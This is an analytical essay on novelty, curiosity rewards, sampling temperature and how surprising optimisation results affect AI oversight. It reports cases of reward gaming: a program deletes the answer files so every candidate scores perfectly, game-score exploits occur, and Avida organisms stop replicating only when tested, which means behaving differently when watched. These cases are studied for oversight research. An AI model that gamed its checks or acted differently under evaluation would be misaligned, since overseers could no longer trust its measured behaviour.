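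"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorts its stories by how the surprise came about, into four groups of eight: fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, bugs, solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected, and resemblances to biology. Sorting them by what each experiment selected for is more useful for finding out whether rewards for novelty were responsible. In 24 stories the experiment selected for a high score on a fitness function, in four for survival, in three for diversity, and in one for whatever a person liked.

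The count involves some judgment. It leaves out Thompson's circuit, which Lehman and colleagues describe only as a comparison. Three of the 24 are borderline, because their programs could also be seen as competing to survive. Moving those three would make the split 21 to seven.

| Case | Group | What the experiment selected for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's block creatures | Fitness function | Average speed over the ground | Tall bodies fell over |
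| GenProg's sorting program | Fitness function | Number of tests passed | The program returned an empty list |
| Q\*bert player | Fitness function | Game score | A bug gave nearly a million points |
| Thompson's circuit (comparison) | Fitness function | Different voltages for two tones | Cells with no wire to the output affected it |
| Ofria's organisms | Survival | Staying alive under a test that killed faster mutants | They stopped replicating during the test |
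| Six-legged robot | Diversity | The fastest gait for each pattern of foot contact | It walked on its elbows |
| Arm with a disabled gripper | Diversity | Moving a box to as many places as possible | It forced its own fingers open |
| Picbreeder car | A person's choice | Pictures that Stanley liked | An alien face turned into a car |

The stories about wrong rewards and bugs should worry an overseer most, since the experimenters usually got something they didn't want. Of these 16 stories, 14 involved a fitness function. In 13 of those 14, candidates scored well through a gap in the formula or a fault in the software. In the other, a robot arm really did reach its target, even though a bug had disabled its main motor. Only one of the 16 stories came from a search for diversity.

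### Loopholes in the measure

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. Some somersaulted to travel further. Sims closed the loophole by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began.

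A later researcher, Krcah, bred similar creatures for jumping and needed more than one attempt at the formula. He first measured the highest point a creature's center of gravity reached, and some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far from the ground the creature's lowest block got, and some creatures scored almost ten times better without jumping. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air. The Lego arm earned its reward in much the same way.

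GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code, and scores each candidate program by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks if there was nothing to compare.

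The program that deleted the files matters more for oversight than the one that returned an empty list, because it corrupted the scores of every other candidate instead of only failing at its own task. Few people would have thought to forbid deleting the files, but making them read-only would have prevented it.

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained game-playing networks with a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s, using only the game score as fitness. In the Atari game Q\*bert, one network finished the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game didn't move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the network kept earning points until the time limit, reaching almost a million. The previous record was about 24,000. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the game's original developers, who had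 worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

The same network used the bug in only eight of 30 test games, although its weights were identical each time and the games differed only in their opening moments. If that proportion holds, a tester who watched five games would miss the exploit about 21% of the time. The exploit also took a lot of optimization to find, and no part of the reward was for trying anything new. After the shorter of two training periods, none of the three training runs averaged more than 8,000 points. After the longer one, about five times as long, one run averaged 263,242 and the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. This fits the view that stronger optimization exposes flaws in a measure, though three runs are very few.

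(The same study found another trick, in which the player lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it, again and again. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player lost a life each time and earned enough points to get it back, while Lehman and colleagues write that the game never counted the lost life. Even a fact-checked anecdote can change slightly in the retelling.)

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

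The story of Thompson's circuit has changed more in the retelling. Lehman and colleagues say the circuit worked only at the temperatures of the laboratory where it evolved. Thompson's original account, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), is less dramatic.

Thompson evolved the wiring of 100 cells on a chip that a computer can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone without a clock or any outside component to time the signal. Fitness was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Thompson had to correct this formula slightly because circuits that just passed the input through would otherwise have scored well enough to trap the search. After about 4,100 generations, the output switched cleanly between the two voltages.

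He then held cells at a constant value to find out which ones the circuit needed to work. It needed only 32, and some of those had no wired path to the output. Thompson suspected that they influenced neighboring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. An engineer working from the wiring diagram would have left those cells out and predicted the circuit's behavior incorrectly.

The circuit's output was much easier to predict than its mechanism. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but began to produce occasional wrong pulses outside it. When Thompson moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He proposed testing future candidates on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that fitness would depend on the conditions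 engineers care about. He had deliberately imposed none of the usual design rules, and his fitness measure ignored temperature and location. Together, these choices explain the odd circuit without any reward for novelty.

### Surprises without a loophole

Eleven of the 24 stories with a fitness function involve no exploit, so flawed measures can't explain all the surprises. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to drive toward a light. The textbook solution connects each light sensor to the opposite wheel, so the robot steers toward the light. Some of the evolved robots backed into the light instead, and others approached it in tight loops. A very large share of the possible controllers spin, and only a tiny share match the textbook design, which needs a delicate balance. Sampling a few thousand random controllers beforehand might have led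 the researchers to expect spinning.

Selection can also surprise people by making behavior *less* variable. Early experiments in evolving computer programs produced longer and longer programs, full of code that did nothing. This happened because random changes to useless code do no damage, so a program padded with it has offspring that behave like their parent. Similarly, when researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, mutation stopped altogether, which helped in the short run but prevented further improvement. Lehman and colleagues report that this problem disappears when selection doesn't focus on short-term fitness, so the surprise in that case came from an ordinary objective that suppressed novelty.

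### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

Charles Ofria's experiment is probably the most relevant to oversight, because its surprise came from the test itself. He worked with Avida, the platform of self-copying programs that Bundy and colleagues later used for their replays. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he had to stop them from getting better at replicating. After each mutation, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system killed it.

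Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test environment's inputs, which were always the same. The test killed any mutant that showed an improvement in that environment, but a mutant that improved everywhere else survived and spread, so the test was selecting for organisms that behaved differently when tested.

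He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then benefit from the task in the normal environment. Repeating the test would have caught most such organisms, because their chance of passing ten independent tests is about one in a thousand. Repetition would not have caught the earlier organisms, which reacted to the test's fixed inputs every time.

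Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the normal environment and killing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. This replaced an occasional test with continuous monitoring of real behavior. He told Discover magazine (2005) that he could control everything in Avida "except I can't get them to stop adapting".

The organisms got no reward for being different from one another. Selection for survival and a test that did not resemble normal conditions were enough to produce the surprising behavior.

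Another Avida experiment suggests that pressure toward variety can make it easier to predict whether an ability will evolve. Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded organisms for performing logic operations, the hardest of which was to compare two numbers bit by bit. This operation evolved in 23 of 50 runs, in a different way each time, using between 17 and 43 instructions. According to Discover, Ofria later repeated the experiment with a limited supply of numbers for the organisms to work on. An operation now earned a smaller reward when many organisms were using it, which favored organisms that did something different. The hardest operation then evolved in every run, and in a fifth of the time. Ofria suspected that having several species evolving at once gave more chances of success.

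### Filling the cells that seemed impossible

The robot that walked on its elbows came from a project to help robots cope with damage. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites, the grid-filling algorithm, to build a store of different gaits for a six-legged robot. For each leg, they recorded the share of time its foot touched the ground, rounded to one of five values from none to all. With six legs, this gave a grid of 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated trials, the grid held about 13,000 gaits. Each was the gait that had carried the robot furthest in five seconds for its pattern of foot contact.

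One cell was for walking with no foot touching the ground. The team thought it would have to stay empty, but the program filled it. A video showed the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The flip didn't count against it because the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second.

The researchers had asked for the fastest gait in every cell, including that one, and they got it, so this is not a loophole of the kind that Sims or GenProg ran into. They had been wrong about what the robot's body could do. Because the grid keeps slow gaits that an ordinary search for speed would discard, asking for diversity makes a search much more likely to keep behavior that its designers had thought impossible. This is a problem for oversight, because people who write safety rules seldom forbid what they believe is impossible.

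But the grid also listed every pattern of foot contact in advance, so the researchers could have found the elbow walker by checking a single cell, or kept it out by removing that cell. They couldn't have learned from the grid that the robot would be upside down, because the descriptor did not record which way up it was. No comparable list included deleting the answer files.

The stored variety also made the robot more dependable. When Cully and colleagues broke or removed legs of the real robot, it tried stored gaits until one performed nearly as well as the best it still predicted for any of them. It found one within 20 trials in 238 of 240 experiments, which included tests of the undamaged robot and of a makeshift repair. An observer could have predicted that the robot would find a reasonably good gait after losing a leg, but not which one.

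A later study lets us check whether the reward for diversity was needed. Brych and Cully (2020), in *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks*, built a simulated robot modeled on the same six-legged machine. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and rewarded only the distance it walked. When the controller's only input was the time, the robot "quite often" flipped onto its back and walked upside down, which it could do because the lower part of each leg extends above the knee.

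So the surprising gait came more from the robot's shape than from the reward for diversity. PPO can add a small bonus for varied actions, but Brych and Cully set it to zero in about three-quarters of the settings they tried, so the bonus is unlikely to explain the result. They also found that MAP-Elites gave more consistent results than PPO across different random seeds and settings. Its best controllers walked about 3 meters within the time limit, compared with 1.5 meters for PPO.

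The story of the arm with the disabled gripper also closely resembles one of the fitness-function stories. Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the program found movements that struck the box at just the right angle to force the fingers apart, so that they gripped the box and the arm could carry it almost anywhere.

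About twenty years earlier, Moriarty and Miikkulainen had evolved networks to move a simulated arm to a target in midair. This is the arm whose main motor a bug had disabled. It turned its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, which swung the whole robot around, and it repeated this until it reached the target. In both cases, the search found a physical way around the loss of one means of acting, even though this search had a single goal and the other was collecting variety. Anyone who disables part of a machine to limit its behavior should test what the remaining parts can do, whatever the search rewards.

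The third diversity story is harmless. An algorithm called an Innovation Engine bred many kinds of pictures at once, using neural networks to score them. Its makers entered some of the pictures in a student art competition at the University of Wyoming, where they won an award. None of the 32 stories comes from novelty search, although Lehman and Stanley, who invented it, both helped write the collection.

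### A surprise with a person choosing every parent

Picbreeder produced a surprise even though a person selects every image that breeds there. Stanley was breeding variations on the alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. After a few more selections, he had a convincing car.

Stanley had seen every generation of pictures but did not foresee the car, because the user never sees the mathematical functions that generate the pictures and determine how much, and in which direction, a single step can change them. Seeing every picture did leave him in control, since any he disliked would have had no descendants. This surprise helped to inspire novelty search, in which no person looks at each result and decides whether it has descendants.

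### How much weight the count can bear

A few of the anecdotes describe clear surprises in experiments that did not reward novelty, which is enough to show that surprises can occur without such a reward. The collection cannot show whether rewarding novelty makes surprises more frequent, because it does not report how often they occur. It contains the most striking stories that people chose to submit and the editors chose to keep, and leaves out the thousands of experiments in which nothing odd happened.

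Knowing how many experiments of each kind were run could even reverse the apparent lesson. The collection has eight times as many stories with a fitness function as with a search for diversity. If the field ran eight times as many experiments with fitness functions, both kinds produced publishable surprises at the same rate. If it ran 50 times as many, a diversity experiment was about six times as likely to produce one. The true ratio is unknown, but it may well be above eight, because fitness functions have always been the usual method, while MAP-Elites appeared only a few years before the collection.

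The choice of stories may also have favored diversity. Jeff Clune, one of the three organizers, worked on both the elbow-walking robot and the Innovation Engine. With only three diversity stories, adding or omitting one changes the comparison substantially. The upside-down robot trained with PPO is better evidence than the count because it allows a comparison of different rewards on nearly the same body, but it is only one case.

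It is also hard to judge how surprising a result was. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome. A reader who has just learned that tall creatures fell over may think that Sims should have seen it coming. They ask readers to trust the experimenters' own reports of surprise, which is reasonable, although memory can exaggerate surprise too, especially in a story someone has told for years. They also report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do. An overseer who had read the collection would still not guess the next exploit, but could reasonably predict that a new fitness function will have one.

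They also give a theoretical reason for surprise. Nobody can know the outcome of many computer programs without running them, a result they trace to Alan Turing's 1936 work. This explains how researchers can be astonished by an algorithm they wrote. The reason applies as much to a search that maximizes speed as to one that fills a grid, so it does not single out novelty. Researchers can still run a program where it can do no harm, which is how they discovered nearly everything in the collection.

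Those places were unusually safe. Lehman, writing alone a year later, points out that most simulated worlds in evolutionary robotics contain only walls and the few objects the task needs, so a robot has nothing valuable to break. The elbow walker was harmless because its simulation was empty. In a furnished room, a search that tried thousands of different behaviors might do more damage than one that settled early on a single behavior, but the anecdotes provide no evidence about that.

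Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they experience surprise. Such a survey could supply the missing rates if it also covered what each experiment selected for, but it would still depend on memory. Researchers would avoid that problem if they wrote down what they considered impossible before each run. Cully's team, for example, could have marked which of their 15,625 cells they expected to stay empty.

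## What do agents do when they are rewarded for curiosity?

Too few of the stories from digital evolution involve searching for variety to allow a fair comparison with searching for ordinary objectives. Reinforcement learning allows a better test, because an experimenter can ignore a game's score and reward the agent only for encountering something unfamiliar.

Designers usually add a curiosity reward to the task reward, so that at step *t* the agent receives *e*ₜ + *i*ₜ, where *e*ₜ comes from the task and *i*ₜ from the agent's own software. They do this mainly when the task seldom gives rewards. For example, an agent rewarded only for getting out of a maze may never get out by moving at random, which leaves it with no reward to learn from.

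### Paying for error or for progress

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) reviews two of his earlier designs. In 1990 he had a neural network predict what the agent would sense next and made the reward proportional to the network's error. This assumed that a large error meant the network was about to learn something. The assumption fails if the error comes from noise or if the network is too weak to improve, so in 1991 he rewarded the network's improvement instead. If *E*ₜ is the error in round *t*, the reward changed from *E*ₜ to roughly *E*ₜ₋₁ − *E*ₜ.

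Suppose an agent can watch either a lamp that is always on, recorded as 1, or a series of coin tosses, recorded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Half the tosses in each round are heads. A predictor guesses a number, and its error is the average squared difference between the guess and the results. After each round, the predictor moves its guess halfway to that round's average result.

| Round | Lamp: guess | Lamp: error | Coin: guess | Coin: error | Progress, same for both |
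|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.41 | – |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.55 | 0.2525 | 0.0075 |
| Much later | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error soon gets almost nothing from the lamp but keeps getting 0.25 a round from the coin forever. An agent rewarded for progress gets at most 0.16 in total from either one, and then has a reason to go elsewhere. Schmidhuber accordingly treats a dark room and a screen of white noise as equally boring. He defines how interesting something is as ∂*B*/∂*t*, where *B* is how compactly the observer can encode it, so interest lasts only while the encoding improves.

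Progress is hard to measure, though. Most of the well-known experiments went back to rewarding error and changed what the predictor had to predict.

### Predicting only what matters to the agent

Leaves moving in a breeze are as unpredictable as a coin, and an agent rewarded for failing to predict every pixel could watch them indefinitely. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, dealt with this by training a network to look at two successive views and work out which action the agent had taken between them. The network reduces each view *s* to a list of features φ(*s*). Since leaves don't help it identify the action, it has no reason to record them. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, giving the reward

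*i*ₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(*s*ₜ₊₁) − φ(*s*ₜ₊₁)‖²

where φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the size of the reward.

They tested this in a nine-room 3D maze with one reward, for reaching a vest 270 steps from the start by the best route. The agent without curiosity never learned to reach it, while the curious agent learned to every time. From a start 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of training runs, presumably two out of three. With white noise over 40% of the picture, the curious agent still achieved a perfect score at the shorter distance, but a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse. When the researchers used random numbers as the curiosity reward, no agent reached the vest.

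In Super Mario Bros., with no reward from the game, the agent got through over 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. When the researchers tried it on the third level, it covered an average distance of 319. After further training there on curiosity alone, the distance fell to 97.5. The agent couldn't get past a certain point, and everything before that point had become familiar, so it had almost no reward left and its skills decayed. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. Continued training on a curiosity reward can therefore spoil behavior that testers have already approved.

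In *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search*, Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues (2022) describe a contest in which the predictor learns to reduce its error while the agent learns to increase it. They call curiosity a "consumable resource" because a place stops giving reward once the predictor has learned it. They also used this error as a fitness score in an evolutionary algorithm, which explored mazes and robot movements better than MAP-Elites without anyone choosing a behavior descriptor. However, this method is harder to oversee than novelty search. Anyone can read novelty search's archive and calculate what it will reward next, but here the record of what is familiar is spread through the weights of a neural network.

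### Fifty-four environments without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with curiosity as their only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They removed both the score and the signal that a game had ended, because the end signal reveals too much about how to play well. In Breakout, for example, an agent rewarded only with one point for each moment it stays alive will score well.

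The curious agents were judged afterwards by the games' own scores. Those that used learned features like Pathak's beat random play in 75% of the Atari games, and those that used the features of an untrained, random network beat it in 70%. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random play. The agent that played 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. in parallel found 11 levels and secret rooms. When curiosity controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew longer until they broke the software that ran the game.

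Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in these games because designers arrange them so that players see new things as they progress. In Breakout, for example, the pattern of bricks gets more complicated each time the ball removes one. So the agents' competence came partly from the games' design, just as much of novelty search's success came from the placement of the maze walls. Houses and offices are not designed so that seeking novelty leads to success.

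The agents also learned to avoid dying. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so dying earned them very little reward. Pathak and colleagues had given the same explanation for why Mario dodged enemies.

### The noisy television

The large-scale study found no agent trapped by randomness in its games, so the researchers built a maze to test for the problem. It had nine rooms, with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents with only that reward never found it, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents did reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

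Pathak's features don't solve this problem. They leave out changes unrelated to the agent's actions, but here the agent's own actions change the picture, and the agent still cannot predict which channel will come up.

An agent stuck at a television is useless but not hard to oversee. Its observations are unpredictable, but anyone who knows about the reward and the television can predict where it will spend its time.

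### Skulls and restarts

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the coin toss from the prediction problem. They gave one network, *f*, random weights and never trained it. A second network, *f̂*, learns to reproduce the first one's output for each view *x* that the agent sees, and the reward is the remaining error:

*i* = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖²

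The same view always has the same correct answer, so the error is high mainly for views unlike those the agent has already seen.

Their main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to get past deadly obstacles and collect rewards that can be hundreds of steps apart. The agents now received the game's score too.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 8,152 |
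| Average human | 4,753 |
| No curiosity reward | 2,497 |
| Reward for error in predicting the next view | 400 |

The agent with the lowest score ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so near a doorway the agent couldn't predict whether one more step would take it through. This randomness was an unintended source of curiosity reward, like a television showing random static.

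The results of random network distillation were hard to predict in this game. Burda and colleagues found a large difference between one average from five training runs and another from ten. They thought early choices, such as going left or right from the first room, probably caused most of the difference.

The researchers also watched the agent play and saw that, once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often stayed around dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that the curiosity reward stays high in these situations because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. They did not count how often this behavior happened or test the explanation.

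The agent's design may have encouraged the risk, because its expected curiosity reward continued into the next game while its expected score stopped at "game over". Burda and colleagues argued that if the curiosity reward stopped there too, a tricky jump toward a secret room would seem too dangerous to try, even though failing would only mean a dull replay of the beginning.

Jumping over skulls and avoiding death both follow from rewarding what is rare. The arithmetic is easy with an older curiosity reward, which gives 1/√*n* for a situation the agent has met *n* times. Suppose the agent has been in a corridor 400 times, in the starting room 10,000 times, and over the skull 25 times. Its reward per step is then 0.05 in the corridor, 0.01 in the starting room, and 0.2 over the skull. A jump gives 0.15 more than another step in the corridor. A fatal jump also means spending ten steps in the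 starting room instead of the corridor, which loses 0.4 in reward. Jumping is therefore worthwhile if the chance of death is below 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%. Once the agent has made 100 jumps in total, the reward over the skull falls to 0.1 and the acceptable risk to 12.5%. After 400 jumps, the skull gives no more reward than the corridor, so the agent has no reason to risk death.

None of these figures measures harm. If the game started a newly generated level after every death, the same formula would reward dying because it would show the agent something new. To predict whether a curious agent will be careful, an overseer needs to know what is rare in the agent's environment and what happens to the agent after an accident.

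### Harm while the agent is learning

An agent that hits a skull in a game does no damage outside the game, but a robot that learns by falling down stairs does damage during training, even if the finished robot never falls. Schmidhuber says openly that his theory ignores the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat."

Researchers call the problem safe exploration, which *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) defines as satisfying the constraints while the agent explores to collect data. The usual form of the problem is

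maximize *J*ᵣ(π) subject to *J*꜀(π) ≤ *d*

where π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), *J*ᵣ is the total reward it can expect in an episode, *J*꜀ is the total cost it can expect, and *d* is the limit. If each collision costs 1 and *d* is 2, the robot may average two collisions an episode. A larger reward can't buy it a third, as it could if the designer merely subtracted a penalty from the reward. But the limit applies to an average, so a single episode might have six collisions. In the terms used for oversight, the constraint promises a rate and not that something will never happen.

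An agent needs some knowledge of the danger to stay within the limit from the first episode. *Conservative Safety Critics* points out that an agent must fail a few times if it learns about danger only from a signal that it has failed. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) accepts some violations of the limit and studies algorithms, some with exploration bonuses, whose total violations grow more slowly than the number of episodes. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps, which, unlike a total, distinguishes a prolonged failure from scattered slips.

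In a small experiment in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a limit on exploration overrode a curiosity reward. An agent on a grid earned bonuses for exploring, but it had to be sufficiently certain that it could get back. When the researchers required complete certainty, the agent would not go east, although the bonuses there were much higher. It went east after they lowered the requirement.

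*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) scaled up the combination of curiosity and a safety limit. Its agent learns a model of its surroundings and earns a curiosity reward for going where the model is least certain, but it may use only policies that should stay within the limit even if the model is wrong in the worst plausible way. As it learns, more policies qualify. After a fixed number of episodes, it turns to the task itself. In standard simulated tests, including ones where the agent worked from images, it broke the limit significantly less often than other methods. The safety guarantee requires someone to supply at least one safe policy at the start, and the proof assumes that small changes in action have limited effects.

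*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a cautious policy. At every step, its program decides whether that policy should take over by adding the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes its next action and then behaves cautiously. If the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the agent goes ahead when the estimate is 3, but the cautious policy takes over when it is 5 (ignoring the method's discounting of later costs). The agent tries riskier actions inside a learned simulation. The method beat its competitors on both safety and performance in simulated tests, and the researchers also ran it on real hardware.

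*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) takes the opposite approach to rewarding curiosity. It uses a memory to add an extra cost near hazards, where a curious agent might collect a bonus. On a set of simulated robots, this method never violated a constraint during training and learned about as fast as the alternatives, or faster. Adding a fixed amount to the estimated cost instead was less reliable, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3.

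### Curiosity in language-model agents

Most agents built on language models have no curiosity reward of this kind. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper co-written by Schmidhuber, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that such agents explore at random rather than out of curiosity. In their view, a curious agent would have to predict how its surroundings respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions to learn, and keep what it learned after the text it is working on is gone. Several training methods that use the word "curiosity" reward a model for unusual wording in its own answers, which Amayuelas and colleagues do not consider curiosity.

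WorldLLM keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language and rewards actions whose results the hypotheses predict badly. Rewarding error worked better than rewarding learning progress because progress was hard to estimate, the same problem that held back Schmidhuber's 1991 design. AutoDiscovery has a model state how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards the change, much like Itti and Baldi's measure of surprise. A third project trained an agent to maximize the learning progress of a language model with fixed weights, but this worked only when the agent's actions did not change the environment.

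Ordinary agents can show very little curiosity. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) examines what agents do when they come across an unexpected solution to their task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, they saw documentation of a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%.

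Engländer counts this as a defect, and the settings that made agents most curious also gave the best results on the unmodified tests. Developers therefore have a reason to want more curiosity. An overseer might disagree, since an agent that takes a ready-made answer in an exam is usually cheating. Agents that are more alert to unexpected opportunities could also be better at finding loopholes, though Engländer's figures don't measure that.

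### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?* (October 2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT put 13 copies of an agent called Eko on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each and gave them nothing to do. Eko ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour the program restored the island and cleared the agent's working context, but kept the text files in which the agent made notes.

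The agents climbed, built towers, drew pictures with the cubes, and played versions of basketball and bowling. One hopped around a ring of eight cubes, following its own rule not to touch the ground. Another drew a new figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It checked its list of earlier figures and picked something that wasn't on it, which is close to what novelty search does with an archive.

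The agents received no score or reward during the 30 hours, for novelty or anything else, and their weights did not change. The researchers did tell them that they were naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. To check whether this description mattered, the researchers ran five more agents without it and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the full description but did far fewer kinds of things. The model and its accompanying software apparently mattered more than the instruction to be curious. Cloos and colleagues don't explain why the Claude agents varied their activities so much. Something in Claude's earlier training may have encouraged it.

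Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu says the agents may just be following the prompt and imitating people. The five extra runs weaken that explanation but don't rule it out, because the program still told those agents to continue whenever they stopped. Phillip Isola, one of the researchers, also rejects the idea that the system "magically decided to play" and points to what it learned from human culture and from its training at Anthropic.

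After watching a few runs, an observer could have predicted the kinds of activity in the next one fairly well, but not the details. Twelve of the 13 agents learned the move needed to climb onto platforms, and the other never got onto one. Six discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, which the island's designers had not known.

The agents also became more capable with experience. When the researchers later asked them to get as many objects as possible onto the island's highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 and new ones 3.5. The two groups differed only in their notes. When every mention of the mid-jump throw was deleted from one agent's files, the time it needed to land a block on the high point rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. A model with frozen weights can therefore still gain abilities if it can keep notes, and a test in the first hour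 would have underestimated what these agents could later do. But the notes were in plain English, so an overseer could have read about the new throw and deleted those passages.

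## Does a higher sampling temperature make a language model harder to oversee?

A language model can give different answers to the same question even if it was never rewarded for novelty, because it picks its words partly by chance. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. Users who want more creative text often raise the temperature, which only requires changing one number.

### From scores to a random draw

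A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

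Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores 5, 2 and 0.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Third token at least once in 100 draws | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.0045% | 0.5% | 0.03 bits |
| 1 | 94.65% | 4.71% | 0.64% | 47% | 0.33 bits |
| 2 | 76.6% | 17.1% | 6.3% | 99.8% | 0.98 bits |

If the third token has probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 independent draws is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes this token about ten times as likely in a single draw. Over 100 draws, the chance of seeing it at least once rises from about 50% to nearly 100%.

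Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. It is calculated as *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, which gives 0 bits when one token is certain and 1.58 bits when three tokens are equally likely. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains that raising the temperature makes the distribution more even. At temperature zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

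A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and most of them make no sense at any given point. Each of these is unlikely, but at a high temperature they can together hold a large share of the probability. Most programs therefore cut off this tail before drawing a token. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 95%, it drops the third token at *T* = 1, where the first two reach 99.4%. At *T* = 2 the first two reach only 93.7%, so top-p keeps the third token too. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) describes this weakness of top-p at high temperatures.

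*Turning Up the Heat* (2024) describes min-p sampling, which instead keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, a token needs a probability of at least 7.7% at *T* = 2, so the third token is excluded and its probability becomes exactly zero. This stops the model from choosing that token but rarely from expressing the same meaning, since there are usually other ways to write it.

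### Why temperature is not a novelty reward

The model's scores, *z*, do not depend on the temperature, *T*. *Before and After Temperature* (2026) distinguishes the distribution the model computes, proportional to exp(*z*), from the one the program samples from, proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). Both rank the tokens in the same order, so the most likely token is the same at every temperature.

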